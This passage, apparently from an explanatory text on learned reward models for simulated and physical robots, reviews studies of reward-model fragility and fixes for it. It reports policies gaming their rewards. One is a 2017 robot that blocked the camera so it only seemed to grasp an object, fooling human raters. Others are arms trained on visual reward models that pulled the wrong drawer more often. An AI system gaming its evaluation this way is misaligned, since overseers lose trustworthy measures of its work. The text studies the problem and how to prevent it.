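Comparisons gathered throughout training cover the movements that one policy passed through, and another policy may pass through different ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether a learned reward still works for a new policy. They trained a HalfCheetah policy and its reward model together, using 2,000 scripted comparisons of 50-step clips collected over 50 rounds. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random starting weights.

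They also varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each length, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each. With longer training, the original policies ran better, but the new policies trained on their reward models ran worse.

The likely reason is that a policy with more training between rounds soon runs well, so most clips show good running and few show the stage between flailing and running, where every new policy has to begin. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. In a small grid world, training the original policy for longer made no significant difference.

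A designer who wants only one backflipping Hopper can keep the policy and discard the reward model. The failure matters if they later want to use a larger network, a better algorithm or a slightly different body.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on stand-in rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, none of which involved a moving body. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

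### When a clip fools the judge

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people watching approved, and the reward model correctly predicted their approval. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

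Overlooking a flaw in a finished policy is a single mistake, but if a rater overlooks it during training, the policy is rewarded for it and learns to produce it more often. This problem affects any judgement that depends on depth or force, such as whether a foot cleared a hurdle or carries the body's weight, or on what happens after the clip ends. In the Hopper's backflip, for example, if many 1.5-second clips end in mid-air, the judge may come to favour a spectacular take-off that makes a safe landing impossible.

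A judge who sees the whole movement can also misjudge it. OpenAI notes that the method is only as good as the evaluator's idea of correct behaviour. Someone who thinks a good flip needs a long backward lean will train a Hopper to lean, whether or not leaning helps it flip.

### Policies trained on visual reward models

A visual reward model scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. It replaces both the human judge and the network trained on the judge's answers, so its scores can reflect errors in interpreting the images as well as the goal. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on such scores to assemble a nut. The reward model often scored the task as successful before it was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded.

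Measuring success would reveal that failure, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is easier to miss. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open, using rewards from Robometer, a visual reward model for robots.

Developers usually check that a learned reward model scores successes above failures, and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, and training with it raised the success rate from 17% to 27%. But the share of attempts in which the arm failed the task and pulled the wrong drawer, the upper one, further open also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the reward instead came from the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points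 and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The remaining failures, in which the arm mostly made little progress, averaged about 0.18. If training maximises the score while penalising distance from the initial policy, the best new policy produces each kind of outcome $c$ with a probability of roughly

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\; e^{\,r_c/\beta}$$

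where $r_c$ is the outcome's average score and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. That is close to what happened. Pulling the wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

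A second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8% of 120 trials with the initial policy to 24% after training on Robometer, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's measurement. This seems to happen because Robometer recognises the action but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

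They turned this explanation into a check that a developer can make before training. The developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt's outcome, and compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a task of stacking one cube and ignoring another, it correctly identified which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

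The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, which is few compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run. For a backflip, the labels might be flips, backward rolls along the ground, and everything else. If the rolls scored above average, training would probably produce more of them. But the check only covers behaviour that the initial policy already shows, and an untrained Hopper neither flips nor rolls backward.

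The errors on the drawer and cube tasks could also be fixed. After each attempt, the program returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing. With this change, the arm stopped stacking the wrong cubes, and its results on the drawer task matched those from training on the simulator's measurement. The fix requires a simulator that can move objects after an attempt. It also has no obvious counterpart for a backflip, where the body itself moves wrongly and there is no other object to put back.

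### Correcting an inaccurate reward model

Collecting fresh comparisons during training has the best evidence for moving bodies, because the 2017 tests compared it directly with collecting comparisons only at the start. Fresh comparisons correct an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it and the judge has seen a clip of it, so a rare dangerous movement may go unnoticed. They also tend to show the policy's current movements. If McKinney and colleagues are right in their explanation, it would help to reserve some comparisons late in training for poor and middling movements, but they did not test this.

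Labels can also target a known failure. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's output raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer's score added little.

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. If five networks make independent errors, averaging them reduces the overrating of the highest-scoring of 100 movements from 2.5 points to about 1.1. In a grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that some policies retrained on a single network earned almost no reward, while every policy retrained on an average of five did at least as well as the original. They used only single networks for HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, so the benefit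 of averaging may not carry over to moving bodies.

A stricter version subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the networks. If three networks score a familiar movement 5, 5 and 5 and an unfamiliar one 9, 8 and 1, the unfamiliar one has the higher average, 6 against 5. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to about 2.4, so the policy stays with the familiar movement. However, networks trained on the same clips can share a mistake. If all of them have learned to reward a high torso instead of standing, they will all give bouncing a similarly high score, so the penalty stays small. The penalty also discourages good movements that are new, such as the first complete backflip.

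Limiting how far the policy may move from known behaviour has had discouraging results. Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the movements on which the reward model had trained, using a network to estimate the distance. Performance got worse because the policy exploited that network too. In the drawer task, gentler training only slowed the damage, since wrong-drawer failures increased steadily with distance from the initial policy. Policies trained on sound rewards moved about as far without this increase in failures, so distance alone doesn't distinguish a harmful change from an improvement.

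Retraining a policy from scratch can reveal a reward model that worked only alongside its original policy, but it doesn't fix the reward model. The test requires several full training runs and a separate measure of success, such as a count of completed flips. Even if the reward model passes, the glucose result suggests that the pass may hold only for training of similar length. And if the reward model has learned to reward blocking the camera, a new policy may learn to block the camera just as well as the old one did.

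### Giving the judge more information

A second camera at right angles to the first would probably have exposed the false grasp, because the hand was unlikely to hide the gap from both. This is an inference from geometry, since OpenAI reported testing only the white lines. More views would help little when a judge has a clear view of the scene but misinterprets the instruction, as Robometer did with the drawers.

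Showing the judge measurements along with the clip addresses the problem more directly. A reading of contact force at the fingers would have shown that the robot held nothing. But the designer has to know which quantity matters, and a judge who looks only at the reading may miss other faults.

The reward model needs the same information as the judge. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding arm's reward model, while the script that judged the attempts still took the food into account. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model received all the relevant information. A policy trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible.

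A reward model may fail to learn a complicated event even when its inputs contain all the information needed to identify it. In the itch-scratching task, the model received the positions and forces that define a scratch but did not learn to recognise one. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. A similar input for the Hopper could record whether it had completed a turn and then landed on its foot. Somebody would have to define that event in code, and a careless definition would leave the same kinds of gaps as a hand-written reward.
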